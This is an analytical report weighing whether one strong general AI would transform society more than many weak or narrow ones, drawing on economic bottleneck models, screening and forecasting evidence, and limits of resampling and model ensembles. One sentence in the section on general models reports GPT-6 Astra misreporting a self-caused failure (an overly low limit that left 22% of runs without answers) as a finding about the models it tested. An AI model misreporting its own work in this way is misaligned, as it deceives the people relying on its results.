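# Why one strong AI may change society more than many weak ones

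## What does it mean to compare one strong AI with many weak ones?

Artificial intelligence (AI) includes many kinds of computer systems, from spelling checkers to chatbots that write software. Some forecasters think one highly capable, general system would change society more than many narrow or weaker ones combined. They believe the ability of the best system matters much more than the number of systems in use. Other researchers expect the large effects to come from networks of many systems, none of them remarkable alone.

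The mathematician I. J. Good made an early form of the claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition appears in the longer excerpt on the e-book site Bookmate, but short versions of the passage, such as the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, omit it.

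Good also expected the explosion to "transform society in an unimaginable way", and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That date has passed, but much of the modern argument still follows his reasoning. Its main addition is the comparison with many weaker machines.

### Difficulty, breadth and number

People who debate the claim often fail to distinguish how difficult a task a system can do, how many kinds of task it can do, and how many copies are running.

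The most widely used scheme for separating difficulty from breadth comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on two scales. Performance is the depth of a system's ability, measured against people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The example ratings in the right-hand column date from September 2023 and do not describe current models.

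| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow systems | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
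| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

AlphaFold shows why an AI's performance and generality need to be measured separately. Its only task is predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, which it does better than the world's top scientists. A chatbot from 2023 was far more general, since it could write a letter and attempt thousands of other tasks, but it did most of them only about as well as an unskilled adult.

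"Many weak AIs" can mean a collection of specialists, each perhaps superhuman in its own field, or a large number of mediocre generalists. An argument that works against the generalists may not apply to the specialists. For instance, ten thousand chatbots that cannot predict protein structures might still be unable to do so together. AlphaFold can already predict them, but it cannot do the rest of a drug company's work.

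Generality also comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues allow only "narrow" and "general", which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They propose five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria. If they are right, there may be no clear date when the first general system arrives.

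Real systems are also uneven. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing a system on each one and reporting what share of a sample of adults it outperforms. They suggest that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead offers a single score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A single score is easier to track from year to year, but it can hide a weakness that would stop a system from doing a whole job.

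*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that running more instances of a model does not make the model smarter, though it might be enough to staff large organisations of digital workers that are collectively much more capable. More copies certainly get more work done, but whether they can also do harder work is one of the main points in dispute.

### Strong, weak and transformative

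Strong AI here means a system that is both highly capable and general. Weak AI means a system that is narrow, or clearly less capable than the strong AI it is compared with. AlphaFold counts as weak because it is narrow, despite its superhuman skill, and the best chatbot of 2023 counts as weak next to the best model of 2026. Some writers use "weak AI" only to mean narrow AI, as the glossary in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) does.

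Strong AI overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Genewein and colleagues use for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They reserve artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every field. Both would count as strong AI compared with today's systems, and most disagreements about this report's claim are sharper for ASI than for AGI.

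In this comparison, "strong" refers only to what an AI system can do, so a machine with no inner life could be strong. Morris and colleagues take the same approach to AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious. Philosophers use "strong AI" differently, following John Searle, who used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains.

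The claim is also about effects on society. AI is usually called transformative if its effect is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. High capability does not guarantee such an effect, since law, ethics or habit may keep a capable system out of use. For this reason, Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, drawing on research into general-purpose technologies, add that a general technology changes a whole society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

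People disagree about whether AGI would be transformative. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the field into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argues that the split owes more to beliefs about history and technological change than to technical knowledge. This seems partly right, because beliefs about how past technologies spread heavily influence these forecasts. But experiments can test some of the points in dispute, such as whether many weak models can match a strong one on a given task.

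### What counts as one system

The word "one" in "one strong AI" is ambiguous. It can refer to a single model, meaning one set of trained parameters that a developer can copy at will. It can refer to a single running system, which may include tools, stored memory and calls to other AI models. Or it can refer to a single organisation, such as a company or a government, that decides what all the copies do.

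A strong model would normally run as thousands of copies, and possibly far more. Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, much as today's language models do. An operator can also copy a system's memory exactly, along with its code, so that every copy starts with the same experience, which no human organisation can arrange for its staff. "One strong AI" can therefore mean a very large workforce built on one design, and the comparison is between many copies of a strong system and many copies of a weak one.

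Deciding what counts as part of a running system is harder. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts, which may also be hard to separate. They concede that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

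If any collection of weak models that achieves a strong result counts as one strong system, then strong systems win by definition. A fairer test uses the same amount of computing power for a few runs of a strong model and for many runs of a weak one, then compares the results.

Control also matters, because a million copies directed by one government can pursue a single plan, while the same copies rented out to a million customers will serve a million purposes and often compete with each other. Morris and colleagues have this sense of "one", a single controller, in mind when they warn that the first nation to achieve ASI may gain a substantial geopolitical or military advantage.

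In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also asked how an intelligence can exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the three forms he described. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all.

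Bostrom counted a large, well-organised collection of lesser minds as one possible form of superintelligence. Such a collective does best on tasks its members can split up and work on at the same time. The reading group's guide gives looking up a fact on the internet as an example of a task that suits speed better. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one.

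Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, since a good enough collective could work on building a smarter individual mind. This is a problem for the view that many weak AIs can never replace a strong one, because they may slowly do so by building one.

### The argument in three premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument for the claim looks like this:

1. Many weak systems cannot be added up to a strong one.
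2. Strong capability may arrive abruptly.
3. The first strong system keeps its lead long enough to matter.

From these, its supporters conclude that the arrival of one strong AI would change society more than many weak ones do together.

Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others. If weak systems do add up, a network of them could produce the large effects before any single strong system exists, and the strong system would then change less when it arrived. If they do not add up but progress is gradual, society would meet a long series of slightly better systems, with no obvious point at which the strong one had arrived. If rivals catch up within weeks, strong AI might still remake the economy, but as a technology that many groups have, much as electricity did. The first premise alone supports the modest conclusion that strength matters more than number, but all three are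 needed to conclude that one particular system would be the turning point. The most extreme version of the premise about the lead is that the first system would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

Good's reasoning mainly supports the premises about abruptness and the lead, because a machine that designs better machines could pull away from everything else. It gives much less support to the premise that many weak AIs don't add up to a strong one, because Good defined the machine as better than any individual person at every intellectual activity, and a large group can sometimes do what no individual can.

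Progress can be extremely fast without being abrupt. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms. At that steady rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten billionfold in ten.

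Researchers who study jumps in progress call a single advance a discontinuity if it is worth many years of progress at the previous rate. The faster the previous trend, the larger an advance has to be to qualify. On the trend above, an advance worth ten years would have to multiply effective compute ten billion times. But effective compute is only an input, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability grows in proportion to it or much more slowly. Steady growth can also seem abrupt to outsiders. A government that reviewed its AI policy every three years would find that effective compute had grown a thousandfold since its last review.

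Genewein and colleagues doubt that human-level AGI would be a single transformative step. They think AI may instead bring a series of transformative changes as it speeds up one field of science and technology after another. That would weaken the case for treating one system's arrival as the decisive event, but it would not show that weak systems could have produced the same changes.

As of December 2026, AI has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues, who list both results, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Work at this level still requires expensive computing. They estimate that, if present trends hold, the computing cost of a fixed piece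 of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

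## Why would one system that does a whole job change more than many that each do a part?

Much of the case for one strong system is that most jobs consist of several tasks, and nobody can deliver the result until all of them are complete. When machines do some of the tasks and a person does the rest, the person's speed limits how quickly the job gets done.

If a machine instantly does a share *s* of a job, measured in working time, the person still has to do the remaining 1 − *s*, so the job can go at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as before. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which gives the most a program can speed up when only part of it runs faster. Real gains are smaller, because machines take some time and somebody usually has to check their work.

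In a job made up of ten one-hour tasks, the gains arrive very unevenly:

| Tasks the machines do | Human hours left | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 5 | 2 times |
| 8 | 2 | 5 times |
| 9 | 1 | 10 times |
| 10 | 0 | No human limit |

If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and each machine takes over one, the first machine saves an hour and raises a worker's output by about a ninth. The ninth also saves an hour, but it doubles output because it cuts the remaining human work from two hours to one. After the tenth, human time no longer limits output. If each machine takes a minute per task, nine machines cut the job from ten hours to 69 minutes, and ten cut it to 10 minutes.

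The number of people needed matters even more than the speed. While one task in ten still needs a person, a firm must find twice as many people to double its output. Once machines do all ten, it can pay for more computing and run more copies of the AI.

On this arithmetic, a system that does the whole job beats any collection of systems that covers nine-tenths of it, however good each one is. For example, AlphaFold could become a thousand times faster without shortening clinical trials at all.

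### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists have a more general version of the argument, in which the tasks in an economy are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, much as extra tyres cannot make up for a missing engine. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), call this "weak link" production because the scarcest tasks limit total output.

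They combine it with "Baumol's cost disease", economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. In one of their calculations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people have almost nothing left to do. Labour still earns about two-thirds of all income, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend little on them.

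Michael Kremer gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, in a theory he named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this theory, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the work of all the good ones.

How much could AI add to an economy with weak links? Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider an extreme case in which AI does some of the economy's tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share *s* of gross domestic product (GDP), output is multiplied by

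(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| What AI does with infinite productivity | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software tasks | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
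| Half of all paid labour, roughly the cognitive half | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in their simulations. At that value, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 1%, and infinitely productive cognitive work would raise it by less than 20%. These results depend heavily on σ, though, and estimates of σ come from an economy in which no machine could do most cognitive work.

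At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/(1 − *s*), as in the ten-task job, but the worker in that job spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti instead hold the output of the remaining tasks constant, which leaves out whatever the displaced workers would go on to produce. Their figures for cognitive work are therefore probably too low.

The same paper has some historical evidence that breadth matters. Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, even with the machines improving at their actual rate. They dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". By their estimate, most of the gain came from using machines for more kinds of work. But that breadth came from many narrow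 machines, such as combine harvesters, industrial robots and office software.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which machines take over research tasks, so that automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have across American private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines can eventually do every essential task. Infinite income shouldn't be taken literally, but it occurs in the model only when there are no weak links left, meaning no essential tasks that machines can't do.

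That supports the view that the last tasks matter most, but other parts of the simulation fit it less well. With the slower rate of improvement, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines ever take over the last 3% of tasks. The tasks also pass to machines gradually and in order, so the model doesn't represent a single system that takes over hundreds of them at once. A strong AI would be closer to a sudden move down the rows of the table.

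Much of the disagreement is about how soon the remaining human tasks will be automated. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that economists and AI researchers differ largely because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint on growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth is nearly 10% in 2040.

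*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives one reason it might come earlier. In the paper's model, machines generate data as they work, and data from one task can help machines take over others. The data also help machines do their existing tasks better and, unlike equipment, don't wear out. Growth then explodes in finite time even when tasks are strong complements, although at first a few sectors may automate quickly while human labour still dominates everywhere else.

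### What a general system has to add

The argument so far applies to any system that automates the last task. A narrow system that took over the tenth task would remove the human limit just as well as a general one. Strong AI matters more only if it can also carry work from one task to the next and handle tasks that nobody planned for, which a tenth narrow system could not do.

The gaps are easy to overlook because job descriptions leave them out. Somebody has to notice that the data from one step do not suit the next, or that the client wanted something else. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation that computers do very quickly. People still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

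*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI does several consecutive steps of a job. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI drafts the report, the data scientist has to check the draft, and that remains the only check even if AI also fetches the data and builds the analysis. But each step added to the chain lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds, so reliability over many steps matters a lot.

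It can therefore make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, if using a person would interrupt a chain of AI steps. Four steps that suit AI should be worth more in a row than scattered through a job. A firm may see little benefit from better AI for years, then reorganise abruptly once the AI is reliable enough for long chains.

Demirer and colleagues tested this against data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's models. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. Similar steps were more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did less of the work when those steps were more scattered. A language model had to supply the order of the tasks for most occupations, but the patterns also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

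Learning also ties the tasks in a job together. According to *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster may add almost nothing, because workers keep doing some of the automatable tasks to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. The gain is larger still if the machines learn by doing and cover a wider range of tasks than any one person could, which is close to a definition of strong AI.

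A system that does a whole job must also handle new tasks. Somebody has to build, test and install a narrow system for the tenth task, and by then the job may have changed. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who used to divide the day between classifying images and consulting physicians. Once AI reads the images, the hospital might have one person do both the consulting and the supervision of the AI, or it might split these between two people. Either way, supervising the AI becomes part of somebody's job, though it hardly existed as a task before. A general system could attempt this new task on the first day, perhaps badly, whereas a narrow system built for another task could not.

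This makes complete, connected coverage of a job valuable, but it doesn't prove that one model has to provide it. The chains that Demirer and colleagues describe could pass through several narrow systems, as long as each produced something the next could use. Whether a network can do that as reliably as a single general system is an empirical question. A supposedly general system with very uneven skills could also fail to finish a job because it can do only nine of the ten tasks.

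### Why the same bottlenecks slow strong AI

A single missing task can hold back one very capable machine just as it can hold back ten machines. A strong AI that can do everything on a computer still cannot lift a patient or sign a document that the law requires a doctor to sign. Jones and Tonetti list work they expect people to keep doing for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics can also be weak links.

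*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes perhaps the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and the use of those products. They argue that use is the slow part because people, organisations and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rearranged the whole building around them, which took decades. Their argument still allows for large effects, since electricity was a "normal" technology in their sense too.

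Past growth gives this view some support. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

The ten-task job shows how much the objection weakens the argument. Suppose that physical work, legal requirements and customers' trust mean people must still do three of the ten hours of work. Narrow systems that do five tasks would double a worker's output, and a strong AI that did all seven available tasks would raise it to 3.3 times the original level. Output with the strong AI would then be only 1.7 times output with the narrow systems, and the hours people can work would still limit it.

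Cost may stop automation earlier. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the cost of making AI more accurate rises so steeply that it is often cheapest, even in the long run, to leave the last part of a task to people. That depends on the price of computing. If the cost of a given piece of AI work keeps falling at least fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, some of those last parts will not stay expensive to automate for long.

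People may also gain from being the bottleneck. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), workers spend the time that machines free up on the remaining tasks, and do them better. Their income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans replies that this may happen, but that firms may employ fewer people if customers don't want much more of the service.

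Many weak systems would need the same legal approval and human labor as one strong system, so this objection does little to favor them. It does more to weaken the prediction of a sudden transformation, though how much depends on whether strong AI could remove some of the obstacles itself, for instance by designing better robots. Strong AI could probably do little to speed up legislation.

Bottlenecks also delay benefits much more than they protect society from harm. Jones points out that damaging a single link in a chain can do great harm, so someone who misused an AI with superhuman programming skill could hack a bank or a virology laboratory without automating anybody's whole job. A system that is superhuman at one thing may be enough to cause this kind of change.

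### What narrow systems have changed

Breast-cancer screening provides some of the best evidence for what a narrow system can do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

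The medical news site ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in the work of reading the images. By the bottleneck formula, the same radiologists could then read about 1.8 times as many images. Breast-cancer care as a whole would speed up by less, since people still have to take the images, perform biopsies and operate. But detection was worth improving by itself, because a woman whose cancer is found earlier benefits even if nobody automates surgery.

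Hurricane forecasting is similar, in that a narrow system improved the weakest part of a process whose other parts already worked. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry found that the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the official forecasts at five days. An extra day of warning is valuable because emergency services already know how to use it.

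These cases fit the bottleneck argument. Under that argument, a narrow system can have a large effect when its task is the bottleneck, but the gains from improving that task alone are limited because some other step will soon become the slowest.

### What general models have changed

General models can already attempt a far wider range of work, but they often fail to finish it to the standard an employer wants. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the two leading models met 65% of the criteria for acceptable work. They count that as a failure, since a manager would have rejected or revised every result. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then reported this as a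 finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%, well up from 65%, but a person may still have to check everything at that level. Epoch's experience with simple charts suggests that people start to automate a task once a model reaches the threshold. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Hong and her colleagues dropped that task from the October test, and Epoch now partly automates it in daily work.

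Tests of whole projects also show that AI does better on parts of a job than on the whole. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (2026) reports that, on 91 tasks drawn from long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent managed 2.5% when that test first appeared. Newer models have since replaced Fable 5, so both figures probably understate what AI can do now.

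Even a model that passed all these tests could not do the whole job in most occupations. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, says in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, meaning it is nearly as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

Employment figures are harder to interpret. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but did not detect a fall in the total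 number employed. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, a news site, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

One plausible reading is that AI now does some of the simpler tasks that firms used to give to beginners. That would be partial automation, and it would not show that a general system has taken over whole jobs. The Canadian figures suggest that something besides AI is also reducing youth hiring.

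### Why the two records are hard to compare

The Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so they can attribute the difference to the AI with some confidence. A general model's effect on hiring is harder to isolate, because nobody can randomly assign the model to one labour market and keep it out of another, and changes in interest rates, trade and the number of graduates affect hiring at the same time.

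It is also hard to weigh an extra day of hurricane warning or a cancer found early against a lost first job. GDP is a poor common measure because it leaves out much of the benefit of better health. Conversable Economist suggests that the health gains from AI research could matter more to people than its contribution to growth. Mammography and hurricane forecasting are also both successes, so a fair account of narrow AI would have to include the systems that hospitals and weather services tried and abandoned.

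Today's general models mostly do parts of jobs, as narrow systems do, so their modest economic record can't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor or the bottleneck argument is right. Slow adoption would explain that record, but so would the models' inability to do the last task in a job. Better evidence would come from work where a general model clearly meets the standard for the whole job. If firms there keep people on for years because of law, habit or customers' trust, the case for slow adoption becomes much stronger. If they hand the work over within months, as Epoch has begun to do with its charts, the last task was what had delayed the change.

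## Can many attempts by weak models replace one attempt by a strong model?

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed occasionally, so a user can run it many times. A hundred runs of a weak model might cost as much as one run of a strong model. The user could also run many different weak models once each. In both cases the attempts are independent, whereas agents in a team can build on each other's partial results. The user then picks one answer, takes a vote or averages the answers.

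If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. A model that solves it 0.01% of the time has only a 1% chance in 100 tries, and needs 10,000 tries to reach 63%. If a strong model solves the problem half the time but costs 100 times as much per try, it is a worse use of money than the 1% model but a much better one than the 0.01% model.

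*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) traces much of the enthusiasm for repeated attempts to a July 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues. Brown's group found that the share of tasks with at least one correct answer rose predictably as the number of attempts grew over several orders of magnitude. This raised the hope that a weak model could match a strong one if it ran often enough.

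The formula requires the value of *p* for each problem, which can't be worked out from an average score. A model that scores 10% on a test may have a 10% chance of solving each problem, in which case 100 tries would solve nearly all of them. But it may instead solve the same tenth of the problems every time and never the rest, so more tries wouldn't help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found that most of the programming problems they studied were either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between.

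Somebody also has to find the one right answer among the wrong ones.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

A verifier is a test that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Mathematicians have an excellent one, the proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. With a proof checker, one success in 10,000 tries is as good as a success on the first, apart from the cost. Most other work has no test this reliable. Programmers, for example, rely on unit tests, which only check that a program gives the correct results on a few sample inputs.

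Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. In 1,000 tries, the verifier would accept 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so only 69% of the accepted answers would be right. If the model were right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers would be right.

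The number of tries does not appear in this formula. More tries make it more likely that some answer passes, but an answer that passes still has only a 69% chance of being right. A strong model that is right 80% of the time on its first try, with no verifier, is therefore more accurate than the 10% model however many tries the weaker model gets. A very weak model needs an extremely strict verifier. For a model that is right 1% of the time to reach 95% accuracy, the verifier could accept only about one in every 1,900 wrong answers.

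Stroebl and colleagues measured this on two sets of short programming problems. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on one set and 50 on the other, kept those that passed the original unit tests, and ran those on a much larger test suite. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

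Weaker models' programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set of tests more often than stronger models' programs did. Even with unlimited tries, several of the weaker models could not match a single try by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the experiment.

When problems differ in difficulty, a program that passes the tests on a later try is also more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues divided the problems for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, into an easy group with 58% of the problems, where 87% of the model's programs were right, and a hard group, where 13% were right. The unit tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs. On those figures, a program that passes on the first try is wrong 16% of the time. If the first try fails, the problem is probably a hard one, so a program that passes on the second try is wrong 42% of the time. After two failures, a program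 that passes on the third try is wrong 58% of the time.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a third try is then worse than giving up, even when computing is free. In the experiments, when accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models compared on this point. But false positives rose much more slowly for some other models, and many more tries were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

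These results come from 2024 models on simple tasks, with tests written by people. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, and the larger test set caught the mistakes. The accuracy limit therefore depends on the quality of the verifier. Where people can build a nearly perfect verifier, many attempts by weak models can still replace one attempt by a strong model. It is much harder to see how anyone would build such a verifier for a business plan.

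### Questions that every model gets wrong

Running one model many times repeats its weaknesses, so using many different models seems better. A user could then take a majority vote of their answers, or use a router, a program that picks a model for each question. A third option is a cascade, which sends each question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low.

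A vote, router or cascade returns an answer that some model in the pool gave, so if every model gets a question wrong, the method does too. The co-failure rate is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, and none of these methods can score above one minus that rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the rate with a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, although only the mathematics test used all of them.

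| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Questions every model missed | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 17 (5.2%) | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 5 (7.9%) | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0 | 100% |

These rates are based on very few questions. The 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1% for mathematics and 2.6% to 17.6% for programming, and the true rate for science could be as high as 3%.

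The science result, which seems to favor large pools, probably comes from the multiple-choice format. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is about one in three million. Some model will nearly always pick the right letter, but the user still has to know which model to believe. When Chen removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, all 18 missed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Five AI judges graded those answers by majority vote. The share missed by all 18 would be 24% if an answer needed all five votes to count as right, and 4% if it needed only one.

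Why don't 67 models cover each other's gaps? If their mistakes were independent, they would almost never all fail together. Chen's explanation is that some questions are too hard for every model. Call the share of such questions *π*, and suppose that on all other questions each model is wrong independently with probability *a*. The co-failure rate of *m* models is then

*π* + (1 − *π*)*a*^*m*

With *π* at 5% and *a* at 30%, one model is wrong on 33.5% of questions, and two models are both wrong on 13.6%. Five models are all wrong on 5.2%, and 67 models on 5.0%, so adding models beyond the first few prevents few additional failures.

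Developers who combine models usually check how often pairs of them make mistakes together, but this can badly understate how often all of them fail together. Using only the pairs, Chen's statistical model predicted that all 67 models would miss the same 2.1% of the mathematics questions, and the real figure was about two and a half times that. Even exact pairwise rates don't determine how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, all three might fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

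Chen's pool included some of the strongest models of June 2026. Removing them could only raise the co-failure rate or leave it unchanged, so a pool of only weak models has the same ceiling or a lower one. Raising the ceiling requires a model that can solve the questions the others miss. That is roughly what people mean by a stronger model, although a specialist in those questions would work as well.

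The measured rates may be too high for current systems. Chen graded only one answer per model, and a model might have solved some of the 17 mathematics problems on a second or hundredth try. The pool also left out models built for long reasoning, and better models have appeared since June. A newer model that solved some of the 17 problems would lower the rate, but the gain would come from the model's strength rather than from the number of models or attempts.

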